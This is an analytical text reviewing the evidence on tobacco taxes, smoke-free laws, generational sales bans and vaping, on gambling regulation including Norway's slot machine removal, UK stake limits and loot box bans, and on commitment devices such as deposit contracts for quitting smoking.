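The CDC estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes cuts demand by 4 per cent. Some smokers quit and others smoke less. Economists call this a price elasticity of −0.4, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price.

Suppose that smokers in one state buy a million packs a month at $8 each, of which $3 is tax. The state raises the tax by 80 cents a pack, and sellers pass all of it on. The price rises by 10 per cent, so sales fall by 4 per cent, to 960,000 packs. At $3.80 a pack, monthly tax revenue rises from $3 million to about $3.65 million. A government can therefore reduce smoking and earn more, though smokers who can't quit pay more. The extra revenue helps to explain why finance ministers tolerate tobacco taxes better than most other countermeasures.

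American history broadly fits the estimate. Cigarette companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, after settling lawsuits with 46 states, and consumption per adult fell by 7.6 per cent the next year, the largest annual drop between the early 1990s and 2004. In April 1993, Philip Morris had cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents to compete with discount brands. Smoking among American high school seniors rose from about 30 per cent to 36.5 per cent during the 1990s, reaching the higher figure by 1997, though the increase had begun before the price cut.

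Smokers can also avoid a tax by switching to something cheaper. In Britain, the share of women smokers who mainly rolled their own cigarettes rose from 2 per cent in 1990 to about 30 per cent in 2018. ASH attributes this partly to the price of ready-made cigarettes. Australia, which taxes tobacco very heavily, now has a large black market. In *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again* (2026), the public health researcher Simon Chapman describes illegal shops selling cigarettes at prices last seen in the late 1990s. Yet fewer Australians smoke than before, according to national data. Cheap cigarettes have apparently not reversed the decline, although smoking might have fallen faster without them.

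### Advertising bans, smoke-free laws and help with quitting

The United States banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, and consumption per adult then rose, from 3,985 cigarettes in 1970 to 4,123 in 1975. One reason may be that the ban also removed anti-smoking messages, which a rule called the Fairness Doctrine had required broadcasters to air for free if they carried cigarette advertisements. Tobacco companies could also move their spending to magazines, billboards and sport. In a 2000 study of 22 rich countries, Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka found that partial bans did little to reduce smoking, while comprehensive bans did reduce it, as one would expect if sellers move to whatever medium remains open.

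Smoke-free laws began as a way to protect other people from smoke, but they also make smoking less convenient. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined 26 workplace studies and found that a complete ban cut the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Employees who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. The evidence on national laws is less consistent for smoking rates and stronger for heart disease. Michelle Sims and colleagues estimated that after England's 2007 law, emergency admissions for heart attacks fell by 2.4 per cent beyond the existing trend, a reduction of about 1,200 in the first year.

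The evidence on treatment is stronger because it comes from randomized trials. Nicotine replacement raises a person's chance of quitting by 50 to 60 per cent. But most attempts fail, so this might mean six successes in 100 attempts instead of four. The effect on a whole country also depends on how many smokers use the treatment, and many quit without any.

### How to divide the credit

Showing that a measure works is easier than determining how much of the decline it caused. Natural experiments can estimate the effect of a single tax or law, but researchers mostly rely on simulations to divide the decline among all the measures. David Levy and colleagues developed one such simulation, SimSmoke, which follows a country's population year by year, using the rates at which people start smoking, quit, relapse and die. When the country adopts a policy, the model changes these rates by a percentage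 taken from earlier studies. The modellers then run the model again without the policies and compare the results.

The effects of different policies usually multiply. If a tax alone cuts smoking by 10 per cent and a smoke-free law alone cuts it by 5 per cent, together they cut it by 14.5 per cent, because 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the smoking remains. When Levy's group applied the model to Brazil from 1989 to 2010, price accounted for almost half of the reduction due to policy. Smoke-free laws and marketing restrictions accounted for about 14 per cent each, and warnings, media campaigns and treatment for smaller shares.

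I would not put much weight on the exact shares, because they largely reflect the percentages that the modellers entered. A close match with actual smoking rates doesn't confirm the shares either, since a larger effect for taxes and a smaller one for advertising rules could add up to the same total.

Public opinion complicates the estimates further. States where people dislike smoking are more likely to tax it, so a comparison between states can mistake the effect of that dislike for the effect of the tax. Philip DeCicca and colleagues measured anti-smoking sentiment in each American state and reported in 2008 that, once they accounted for it, price had only a weak and statistically insignificant effect on whether teenagers smoked. Other research, including studies the CDC cites, found that teenagers respond to price more than adults do. The effect of price on total consumption is better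 established, since prices have changed many times, by different amounts and in many places. The effect of information is the hardest to isolate because it reached everyone at about the same time.

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of tobacco control without working out how much each measure contributed. In 2014 Theodore Holford and colleagues compared actual American smoking with a scenario in which people kept starting and quitting as they had before 1964. They estimated that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths by 2012, and that smoking had still caused 17.7 million.

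### Smoking as a social habit

Many of these measures reinforce one another by changing social norms. When a smoke-free law makes smokers go outside, fewer people see smoking as normal, so the next restriction meets less opposition. Quitting may also spread directly from one person to another.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tested this in 2008 with records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Participants had named relatives and a close friend as contacts, and many of those people were also in the study, so Christakis and Fowler could map the connections among 12,067 people between 1971 and 2003. When a husband or wife quit, the other's chance of smoking fell by 67 per cent. The figure was 36 per cent for a friend, 34 per cent for a colleague in a small firm and 25 per cent for a brother or sister. Whole clusters of connected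 people quit at around the same time, and the remaining smokers moved towards the edges of the network.

Influence is only one explanation for this pattern. People choose friends who resemble them, and friends may face the same tax or workplace ban. Christakis and Fowler partly addressed this by looking at friendships that only one person had named. If Ann names Beth as a friend but Beth does not name Ann, Beth should influence Ann more than Ann influences Beth, whereas a shared tax would affect both equally. In 2011 Russell Lyons objected that the differences they found between the two directions were not statistically significant. The same year, Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that researchers generally can't use such data to separate influence from similarity unless they have measured every relevant trait. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher had already used similar methods to find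 that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread among teenage friends.

A natural experiment that did not rely on the network method supports the claim that people influence each other's smoking. David Cutler and Edward Glaeser studied people whose spouses worked somewhere that had banned smoking. The ban affected one partner directly, so any change in the other probably came through the marriage. They estimated that having a spouse who smokes makes a person 40 per cent more likely to smoke. Social influence on smoking is therefore probably real, at least within couples, but the Framingham percentages do not reliably measure its size.

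### Who still smokes

In Britain, 45.6 per cent of adults smoked in 1974. In the UK in 2025, 9.8 per cent did, or about 4.9 million people, according to the Office for National Statistics report *Adult smoking habits in the UK*. The fall has been steepest among people aged 18 to 24, from 25.7 per cent in 2011 to 7.2 per cent.

Poorer people have benefited least from the decline in smoking. In 2025, 16.9 per cent of people in routine and manual jobs smoked, compared with 5.9 per cent of those in managerial and professional jobs. The figure was 23.2 per cent among tenants in social housing and 40.5 per cent among adults in England with serious mental illness. The gap by education is even wider. In 2024, 25.5 per cent of people without qualifications smoked, compared with 5.1 per cent of those with a degree, according to the ONS's *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025).

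Smoking remains more common among people on low incomes, which is awkward for defenders of tobacco taxes because studies suggest that this group responds more strongly to price. These findings are compatible because poorer people may quit in larger numbers after a tax rise and still be more likely to start smoking, more dependent and surrounded by other smokers. Those who keep smoking lose a larger share of their income to the tax. Lack of motivation is a poor explanation for continued smoking, because 52 per cent of British smokers in 2025 said they intended to quit.

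The number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, about one adult in five, according to *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a summary by the Pan American Health Organization. In the World Health Organization's South-East Asia region, the share of men using tobacco fell from 70 to 37 per cent. In its Western Pacific region, 43.3 per cent of men still used tobacco. Africa has the lowest rate of any region, 9.5 per cent, but its number of users continues to rise because its population is growing fast.

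### Bans by year of birth

Most tobacco laws make smoking more expensive or less convenient but still allow cigarettes to be sold. The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, will gradually end legal tobacco sales. From 1 January 2027, no shop may sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become.

The ban covers heated tobacco, herbal cigarettes and cigarette papers as well as ordinary tobacco, which closes some obvious routes for displacement. It applies to sellers and to adults who buy on a younger person's behalf. ASH stresses that the Act does not make it an offence for the younger person to buy, possess or smoke tobacco. The other main measures arrive in stages:

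| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2026 | No sale of nicotine pouches or nicotine-free vapes to under-18s; no free samples or vending machines for vapes |
| 1 January 2027 | No tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 |
| 1 June 2027 | Ban on advertising and sponsorship of vapes and other nicotine products |
| 2027 to 2029, after consultation | Possible limits on vape packaging, flavours and displays; retail licensing; new smoke-free and vape-free places |

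The sales ban will change little at first, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it starts. Its effect depends on how many of the people covered would otherwise have started smoking as adults, and how many get cigarettes from older friends or illegal sellers. Some encouraging evidence comes from England, which raised the minimum age from 16 to 18 in 2007. Jenny Fidler and Robert West found that smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds fell from 23.7 to 16.6 per cent after the change, a larger drop than among older people.

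Official modelling cited in ASH's *New year, new smokefree future* predicts that almost no one aged 14 to 30 will smoke by 2050 and that 154,800 deaths will be prevented by 2100. That equals only two or three years of smoking deaths at the current rate, because few young people now smoke and those who do mostly die decades later. Most people whom smoking will kill in the next thirty years can still buy cigarettes legally, so the ban does not replace help with quitting.

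New Zealand passed a similar law in December 2022, with the same cut-off date of birth. It would also have removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes and cut the number of shops selling them by about nine tenths. Modelling suggested that the nicotine limit would produce most of the health gains, because it would have weakened cigarettes for smokers of all ages. A new government repealed the law in early 2024, before any of these measures took effect. Britain's ban faces the same risk, since it will take decades to work and any government elected in that time could repeal it.

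According to the University of Bath, the Maldives enacted a generational ban in May 2025, and it has been in force since that November. It forbids anyone born on or after 1 January 2007, including tourists, to buy or use tobacco. In 2021, Brookline, Massachusetts, banned tobacco sales to anyone born in this century. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2024, and more than a dozen nearby towns have adopted similar ones. Residents can still drive to a shop elsewhere, so the towns are a weak test of what a national ban would do.

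### Vaping

An electronic cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. It burns no tobacco, so it avoids most of the toxic substances in smoke. According to one survey, 9.9 per cent of people aged 16 and over in Great Britain vaped in 2025 and 8.7 per cent smoked.

There is good evidence that vapes help people stop smoking. Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to vapes or to nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. After a year, 18 per cent of the vaping group had quit smoking, against 9.9 per cent of the other group. A 2025 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research, also found that for every 100 people who tried to quit, roughly four more succeeded with vapes than with nicotine replacement.

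Most of these people continue to take nicotine. Among those in Hajek's trial who had quit smoking, 80 per cent of the vaping group were still vaping after a year, while 9 per cent of the other group were still using nicotine replacement. This is a poor result for ending addiction but probably a very good one for preventing cancer and lung disease, though nobody has yet vaped long enough to show the effects of forty years' use.

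The case against vaping is mostly about people who would never have smoked. The WHO estimates that more than 100 million people vape, including at least 15 million aged 13 to 15, and accuses the industry of using new products to recruit children. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) reports that more than 370,000 children in Britain vape regularly. Among British adults in 2024, 20.8 per cent of former smokers vaped, compared with 2.7 per cent of those who had never smoked.

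It is harder to determine whether vaping leads young people to smoke. Samir Soneji and colleagues combined nine studies in 2017 and found that about 30 per cent of young people who had tried vaping later tried smoking, against 8 per cent of those who had not. But teenagers who try vaping may already be more willing to try cigarettes. National trends also count against a large effect. By 2019, vaping among American high school students had reached 27.5 per cent, while 5.8 per cent smoked. By 2024, only 1.7 per cent smoked. Vaping could still have led some young people to smoke while keeping a larger number from smoking.

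Restrictions on vapes can also push people back towards cigarettes. Minnesota imposed a 95 per cent tax on the wholesale price of vapes, and Henry Saffer and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 32,400 more adults in the state would have quit smoking without it. The British Act is meant to allow for this by leaving vapes on sale to adults while banning their advertising. Its possible limits on flavours are riskier, because many adults who switch from cigarettes like the same sweet flavours that attract teenagers.

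## Gambling: regulating the design of slot machines and loot boxes

Most measures against smoking changed the price of cigarettes, their advertising or where people could smoke. Gambling regulators have more often tried to change the product itself. A modern slot machine is a computer, so regulators can set how fast it plays, how much money it accepts and what it shows after a loss. Loot boxes, the paid random rewards in video games, work on similar principles, but governments have found them much harder to control.

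### Speed, stakes and misleading wins

A gambler's average losses depend on how fast the game runs and how much each spin costs:

Expected loss per hour = spins per hour × stake per spin × share of stakes the operator keeps

In Britain each spin of an online slot game must last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. If the operator keeps 5 per cent of stakes, someone who plays without pause will lose £360 an hour on average at £5 a spin, or £144 at £2. A five-second minimum would halve these losses and give people more time to think about stopping.

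Some slot machines present losses as wins. A player who bets £1 across twenty lines might get 30p back on one of them and hear the winning music despite being 70p down. In 2010 Mike Dixon, Kevin Harrigan and colleagues found that novice players sweated about as much after these disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses.

The evidence on near-misses, losing results that look almost like wins, is less consistent. Luke Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that near-misses felt worse than other losses but made people keener to continue, at least when they had chosen the symbol themselves. In 2020 Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the research, ran new experiments with pigeons and people, and found little evidence that near-misses prolong play. Nevada's regulators had already acted in 1989, when they stopped the manufacturer Universal from programming its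 machines to replace an ordinary loss with a near-miss. They still let manufacturers weight the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just above or below the winning line.

### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery shops, shopping centres and bus stations. More than a hundred private companies ran them. As more people sought help for gambling problems, the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly. The private companies went to court. During the case, the government banned banknote acceptors from 1 July 2006, so players had to use coins. The Supreme Court ruled for the state in 2007, and the machines were removed at the end of June that year.

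Norsk Tipping introduced replacement machines, mainly from 2009, but only about a fifth as many as before. Players need a personal card to use them, which allows a central computer to enforce a maximum loss. Players can also set a lower limit or exclude themselves.

Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, used telephone surveys of about 28,000 people to estimate how many Norwegians had gambled in the previous year:

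| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Exposure to slot machines clearly collapsed. Some gambling moved elsewhere, especially among women, who played more in bingo halls, where similar machines remained. But the increases in gambling in bingo halls and on foreign websites were tiny compared with the fall in slot machine use.

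The revenue figures are consistent with more displacement to other games. Gamblers' total losses fell from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines made up 45 per cent of the 2005 total, or about 5.3 billion, so losses on other games must have risen by roughly 1.5 billion. Some of that rise could be former slot players spending more on games they already played, which a survey of participation would miss, and some would probably have happened anyway.

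Harm seems to have fallen too, at least for a while. Calls to the national gambling helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, proportionally about twice as much as revenue. On the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire, a score of 3 or more indicates at least a moderate risk of gambling problems. The share of people scoring that high fell from 5.5 per cent in 2005 to 3.6 per cent in 2008, rose to 4.4 per cent in 2010 and fell to 3.0 per cent in 2013. The surveys used different methods, so small changes between them mean little.

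Two studies disagree about how the ban affected the heaviest players, who matter most. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former machine players and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after the ban. Even the most active players cut back, and there was no sign of an illegal market or a move to other games. However, both surveys were done in 2007, so players had only a few months to find an alternative.

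*Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits*, a less encouraging study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that only about half of frequent slot players had cut back significantly or stopped, while the rest gambled as much as before or more. This is based on telephone interviews with 48 gamblers, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem. With so small a sample, the true proportion could easily be 40 or 60 per cent. SINTEF's larger surveys before and after the ban found no significant change in how common gambling problems were, but these problems are so rare that a survey can miss a moderate decline.

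The Norwegian evidence has no comparison group, and gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark over these years, so the ban can't account for all of Norway's decline. But gambling fell gradually in Sweden, while in Norway it fell fastest between 2005 and 2007, when the government was restricting the machines. Part of Norway's decline came before the machines were removed. Among teenagers, both gambling and signs of problem gambling decreased after the machines were limited to coins, which suggests that even a small inconvenience helped.

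The later figures are less favourable. In 2014 Norsk Tipping launched its own online casino games, similar to the machines that had been removed, to attract people away from foreign sites. It required players to set a loss limit. Use of foreign sites then stayed roughly level despite heavy advertising by their operators. But more people played such games overall, and the share with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems was back to 4.5 per cent by 2019. Engebø and colleagues mention riskier games and gambling on mobile phones as possible causes.

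### Britain's limits on speed and stakes

Britain kept its machines but restricted how they work. Fixed-odds betting terminals, which offer roulette and other games on a screen, spread through betting shops in the early 2000s. Customers could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, or £300 a minute. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2, or £6 a minute. Slot games on the same terminals already had a £2 limit, but they allow a bet every 2.5 seconds, so a fast player can still stake £48 a minute.

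Some bookmakers tried to avoid the new limit immediately. Betfred and Paddy Power introduced roulette-like games with much higher stakes, then withdrew them after the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, objected. William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. The machines are still profitable, however. From January to March 2026, the largest betting shop chains took £276 million from their customers on machines, an average of £12.48 a session, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026).

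Online slots had no legal stake limit in 2019, but in October 2021 the Commission introduced design rules for them. The rules set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin and banned autoplay and features that speed up play. According to the law firm Wiggin, they also banned sounds or images that suggest a win when players get back no more than they staked.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before these rules with the six months after. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8 to 6.9 per cent, and the share of accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent. The Commission's policy director called these "indications of reduced play intensity", according to CMS Law-Now's *Gambling Commission evaluates online games design changes* (2023).

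That description is fair for the average session, but total gambling did not fall. Sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month. Sessions of over an hour made up a smaller share of the total, but their number still rose by about 6 per cent. Spins rose from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. The Gambling Commission found no sizeable displacement to other gambling products, which is unsurprising given that slot play was still growing. The comparison is crude, because the earlier period covered the spring and summer of 2021, when lockdown was ending and people had more reasons to go out.

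Stake limits for online slot games followed in 2025. The limit has been £5 a spin since 9 April, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May. The table compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from percentage changes the Commission published. Gross gambling yield is the money gamblers stake minus what they win back.

| Online slots, January to March | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
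|---|---|---|---|
| Gross gambling yield per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −5% |
| Sessions | about 171 million | 202 million | +18% |
| Total yield | about £690 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | about 23.5 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Yield per spin | about 2.9p | 3.1p | +5% |

In the first three rows, total yield is yield per session multiplied by the number of sessions. Yield per session fell to 3.82 ÷ 4.01 = 0.953 times its earlier level, while the number of sessions rose to 1.18 times its earlier level, and 0.953 × 1.18 is about 1.12. Gamblers therefore lost 12 per cent more in total, although someone who looked only at the average session would conclude that the limits had reduced losses.

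The fall in yield per session may not be real, because some operators changed how they measure session length during the year. If a company starts counting one long visit as two sessions, yield per session falls even if nobody gambles less. Yield per spin and yield per account don't depend on how sessions are defined, and they rose by about 5 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. The number of active accounts also rose by 6 per cent.

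The limits may still have worked. They affect only the few people who would otherwise stake more. Even before the 2021 rules, fewer than 4 per cent of spins cost more than £2. A £5 limit could prevent severe losses for a small group and hardly change the average. Nobody knows how fast yield would have grown without the limit, because it applied to the whole country at once. A better test would compare customers just under 25 with those just over 25, who are similar in most ways but have different limits.

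In the 2023 proposals that led to the stake limits, the government projected that the whole package of reforms would cost the industry about £812 million in yield (Focus Gaming News, *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study*). Online casino yield, which includes slots, rose by 14.8 per cent to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*), though it could have grown faster without the reforms. The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating several of the reforms, including the stake limits, using surveys, interviews and data from operators. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, promised a report by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December.

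The industry often warns that strict rules drive people to illegal sites. *UKGC Study* (2026), a Gambling Commission study of bank payments, suggests that many people use illegal sites alongside legal ones. Among people who had paid illegal sites repeatedly, 91 per cent also used licensed operators, and 45 per cent scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. Limits on licensed sites may therefore not cover all the losses of the most vulnerable gamblers.

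New machines in shops and arcades will get some of the online protections from June 2027. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) lists time and loss limits, a display of how much the player has won or lost, and bans on "turbo" play and buttons that stop the reels early. Existing machines are exempt, so operators can avoid the rules for years by keeping them.

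### Loot boxes and the Belgian ban

Players buy a loot box, which might be a chest, a prize wheel or a pack of cards, without knowing what they will get. The football game *EA Sports FC* sells packs of footballers this way. An 11-year-old told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that when he gets a really good pack he wants to do it again and again, and then all the money is gone. The same report, *Vil endre lova for å hindre barn i å bli speleavhengige* (Saugstad and Eikrem, 2026), cites a survey in which 27.7 per cent of Norwegians aged 12 to 17 had bought a loot box in the past year.

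Most gambling laws do not cover loot boxes. Fossum (2026), in *Kommentar*, explains that Norwegian law defines gambling by three conditions: the player pays, chance decides the result, and the prize has real monetary value. Loot boxes meet the first two, but a costume that exists only inside a game arguably fails the third, even though players sell whole accounts to one another.

Belgium interpreted its law more strictly. In 2018 its Gaming Commission declared that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. Some large publishers complied. Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency for its football packs there, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games.

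Many other companies ignored Belgium's ban on loot boxes. Xiao's *Breaking Ban* examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from paid random rewards, as did 80.2 per cent of the games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over. Xiao thinks the ban may have protected players of a few famous games while rewarding companies that broke the law, since games that kept their loot boxes could take customers from games that left the country.

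*Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* (Karhulahti, 2022) includes the reviews of this study and some useful objections to it. A count of games does not show how much Belgians spent on loot boxes, or whether they spent less than before. Xiao got round one company's block, but a reviewer pointed out that this doesn't show players were doing so. Karhulahti compares the ban to Finland's bicycle helmet law, which carries no fine. Helmet use there still rose gradually from 35 to 60 per cent. The comparison is too favourable to the ban, because cyclists have some reason to wear helmets, while companies that give up loot boxes lose money.

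Weaker rules have had similar problems. China has required games to publish loot box odds since 2017. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 96 per cent of leading games with loot boxes did so, but only about one in twenty showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. In Britain, where disclosure depended on the industry's own rules, 64 per cent published the odds. An audit found poor compliance with Dutch consumer guidelines. Xiao and Lund's *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* found that British companies often broke a later set of voluntary principles without consequences.

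South Korea may be an exception. It has required companies to disclose odds since March 2024, and a headline about the law, TechXplore's *South Korea's loot box law shows strong results* (2025), is much more favourable than headlines about Belgium. Disclosure is a limited goal, though, because a player who knows that the best card appears in one pack out of 200 may still buy another.

### New laws and the case against bans

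Brazil has gone furthest, with a law of September 2025 that prohibits loot boxes in games aimed at children and adolescents or likely to attract them (Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, English translation, 2025). The law took full effect on 17 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Enforcement of Brazil’s ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026). Penalties include suspension of a company's activities and fines of up to 10 per cent of its group's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Companies whose services are prohibited for under-18s can't rely on users to state their own age.

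Publishers can keep their loot boxes if they exclude children. Таран (2026), in *Brazilians under 18 are banned from playing games that contain loot boxes*, reports that games from Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, now have an 18+ rating in Brazil. A teenager who obeys the rating loses the whole game, not just the loot box, but the rating may change nothing for one who uses a parent's account.

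The European Commission proposed a similar restriction on 11 November 2026 in its Digital Fairness Act. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, explains that the proposal would ban companies from selling loot boxes in games directed at minors, or to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be under 18. Adults could still buy them, but would see the odds and could switch the feature off. The European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on the text.

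Age ratings could make this proposal stricter than it looks. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European rating system, has rated games that sell random items at least 16, which moved *EA Sports FC* up from 3. The industry reads the draft as treating every game rated below 18 as directed at children. If that is right, a game rated 16 would have to drop its loot boxes or seek an 18 rating.

Norway is consulting until 12 January 2027 on a ban of its own. One option is to delete the condition that a prize must have monetary value, but Fossum warns that this could also cover packs of Pokémon cards. Britain still prefers voluntary action. The culture department's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (DCMS, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of nearly 2,500 children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. It also found that the protections the industry adopted in 2023 had not been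 fully effective. According to Tupikova's *UK Loot Box Plan* (2026), the industry is due to produce a plan in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow.

The argument against bans is partly about enforcement. Xiao says that an unenforced ban gives parents a false sense of security, and that the most dedicated players, who are probably also the highest spenders, can get round technical blocks. Fossum would be happy to see loot boxes go, but notes that Norway expects to need at most one extra full-time employee to police tens of thousands of new games. Norway's slot machine ban was easier to enforce because inspectors could see whether a bus station still had a machine. Apple, Google and the console makers control most of the shops where people buy games, so making them legally responsible would be more practical than pursuing every developer.

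It is also unclear how much harm a ban would prevent. People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems, but the gambling problems may be what leads them to buy loot boxes. The British government concluded in 2022 that research had not established which causes which. Xiao adds that even a well-enforced ban has disadvantages, since it takes loot boxes away from people who enjoy them without coming to harm. One of his reviewers replied that if 99 people enjoy a game slightly less and one avoids crippling debt and depression, it would be strange to count only the number of people affected.

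## Binding oneself: commitment devices and gambling self-exclusion

A commitment device is a way for people to restrict or penalize their own future choices. Unlike a ban on loot boxes, it applies only to those who ask for it. Smokers have staked money on quitting, and hundreds of thousands of gamblers have told gambling companies to turn them away.

### Why people restrict their own choices

Someone who always did what they had planned would have no use for such an arrangement. It makes sense for people with present bias, who give extra weight to what happens now and so reverse their plans when the moment comes. Economists often describe this with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson made popular in 1997:

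Value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit minus the harm a person gets today, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. Delta represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks value by the same proportion for each day of delay. Beta applies the same extra discount to everything after today.

Suppose a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure immediately and 12 units of harm later, and a smoker has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1.

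| When she decides | Pleasure | Harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Abstain |
| At the moment | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Smoke |

The cigarette is the same in both rows, but in the second its pleasure is immediate and therefore not discounted. Her choice reverses like this whenever the harm is between 10 and 14.3 units (10 ÷ 0.7). An immediate fine of more than 1.6 units would prevent the reversal, but a fine she pays later would have to exceed 2.3 units because beta discounts it too.

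A smoker will arrange a penalty for smoking only if she foresees that she will change her mind about quitting. Economists call people who foresee this "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". A naive smoker expects to abstain tomorrow without a penalty, so she turns down the commitment device.

Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the smoker thinks her beta is 0.8. She expects to give in, because the later cost will feel like only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. She therefore agrees to a later penalty of 1 unit, which should raise the cost she feels to 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. But her beta is really 0.7, so the cost she feels is only 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. She smokes and pays the penalty too, which leaves her worse off than she would have been without the device.

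### Staking money on quitting

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a deposit contract among 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A bank offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Most could have a collector pick up their deposits every week. Smokers who passed a urine test for nicotine after the six months got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

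Only 83 smokers, or 11 per cent, accepted the offer. By the end they had deposited $11 on average, about a fifth of a month's income, and 54 of them failed the test and lost their money. The offer still seems to have helped. In a surprise test at 12 months, with no deposits at stake, roughly 9 to 15 per cent of a control group passed. The pass rate among smokers who had received the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people the researchers couldn't test.

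The contract alone can't explain an effect of that size. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed at 12 months. They made up 2.7 per cent of those who got the offer, which is below even the lowest estimate of the effect. Perhaps the offer encouraged some people who declined it, as Giné and colleagues suggest, or chance inflated the result.

The signers seem to have been partly sophisticated. Two thirds said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke, compared with half of those who declined. But they were also more optimistic, with 74 per cent expecting to quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Another group of smokers in the trial was offered free cards with pictures of the damage smoking does. Nearly everyone took one, but the cards had no detectable effect.

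A larger American trial compared deposits with plain rewards. Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, enrolled 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back with about $650 more if they quit. Some versions tied payments to the results of a group of six, but this made little difference.

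Ninety per cent of people offered rewards accepted them, but only 13.7 per cent of those offered deposits did, although both schemes paid people who quit about the same. Some may not have had $150 to deposit. After six months, 15.7 per cent of everyone assigned to rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2 per cent for deposits and 6.0 per cent for usual care.

Among people who accepted the scheme they were offered, the order reversed, and 52.3 per cent quit with deposits compared with 17.1 per cent with rewards. Much of that gap arose because people willing to risk $150 were more determined to begin with. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits produced 13.2 percentage points more quitters than rewards among people who would accept either scheme (confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8).

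The effect on everyone who gets an offer is the share who accept multiplied by the effect on those who accept. The table uses the trial's adjusted estimates and shows how many more people quit than would be expected under usual care.

| | Accepted | Extra quitters per 100 who accepted | Extra quitters per 100 offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 90.0% | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| Deposits | 13.7% | 30.8 | 4.2 |

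Deposits would match rewards only if about 31 per cent of people offered them signed up, and if the additional participants responded as well as the keen minority did. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted researchers to test whether smaller deposits would attract more people, and thought rewards were much more promising if nothing could raise uptake. Someone else has to pay for rewards, but an employer may gain from doing so, since one estimate puts the extra cost of employing a smoker at $5,816 a year.

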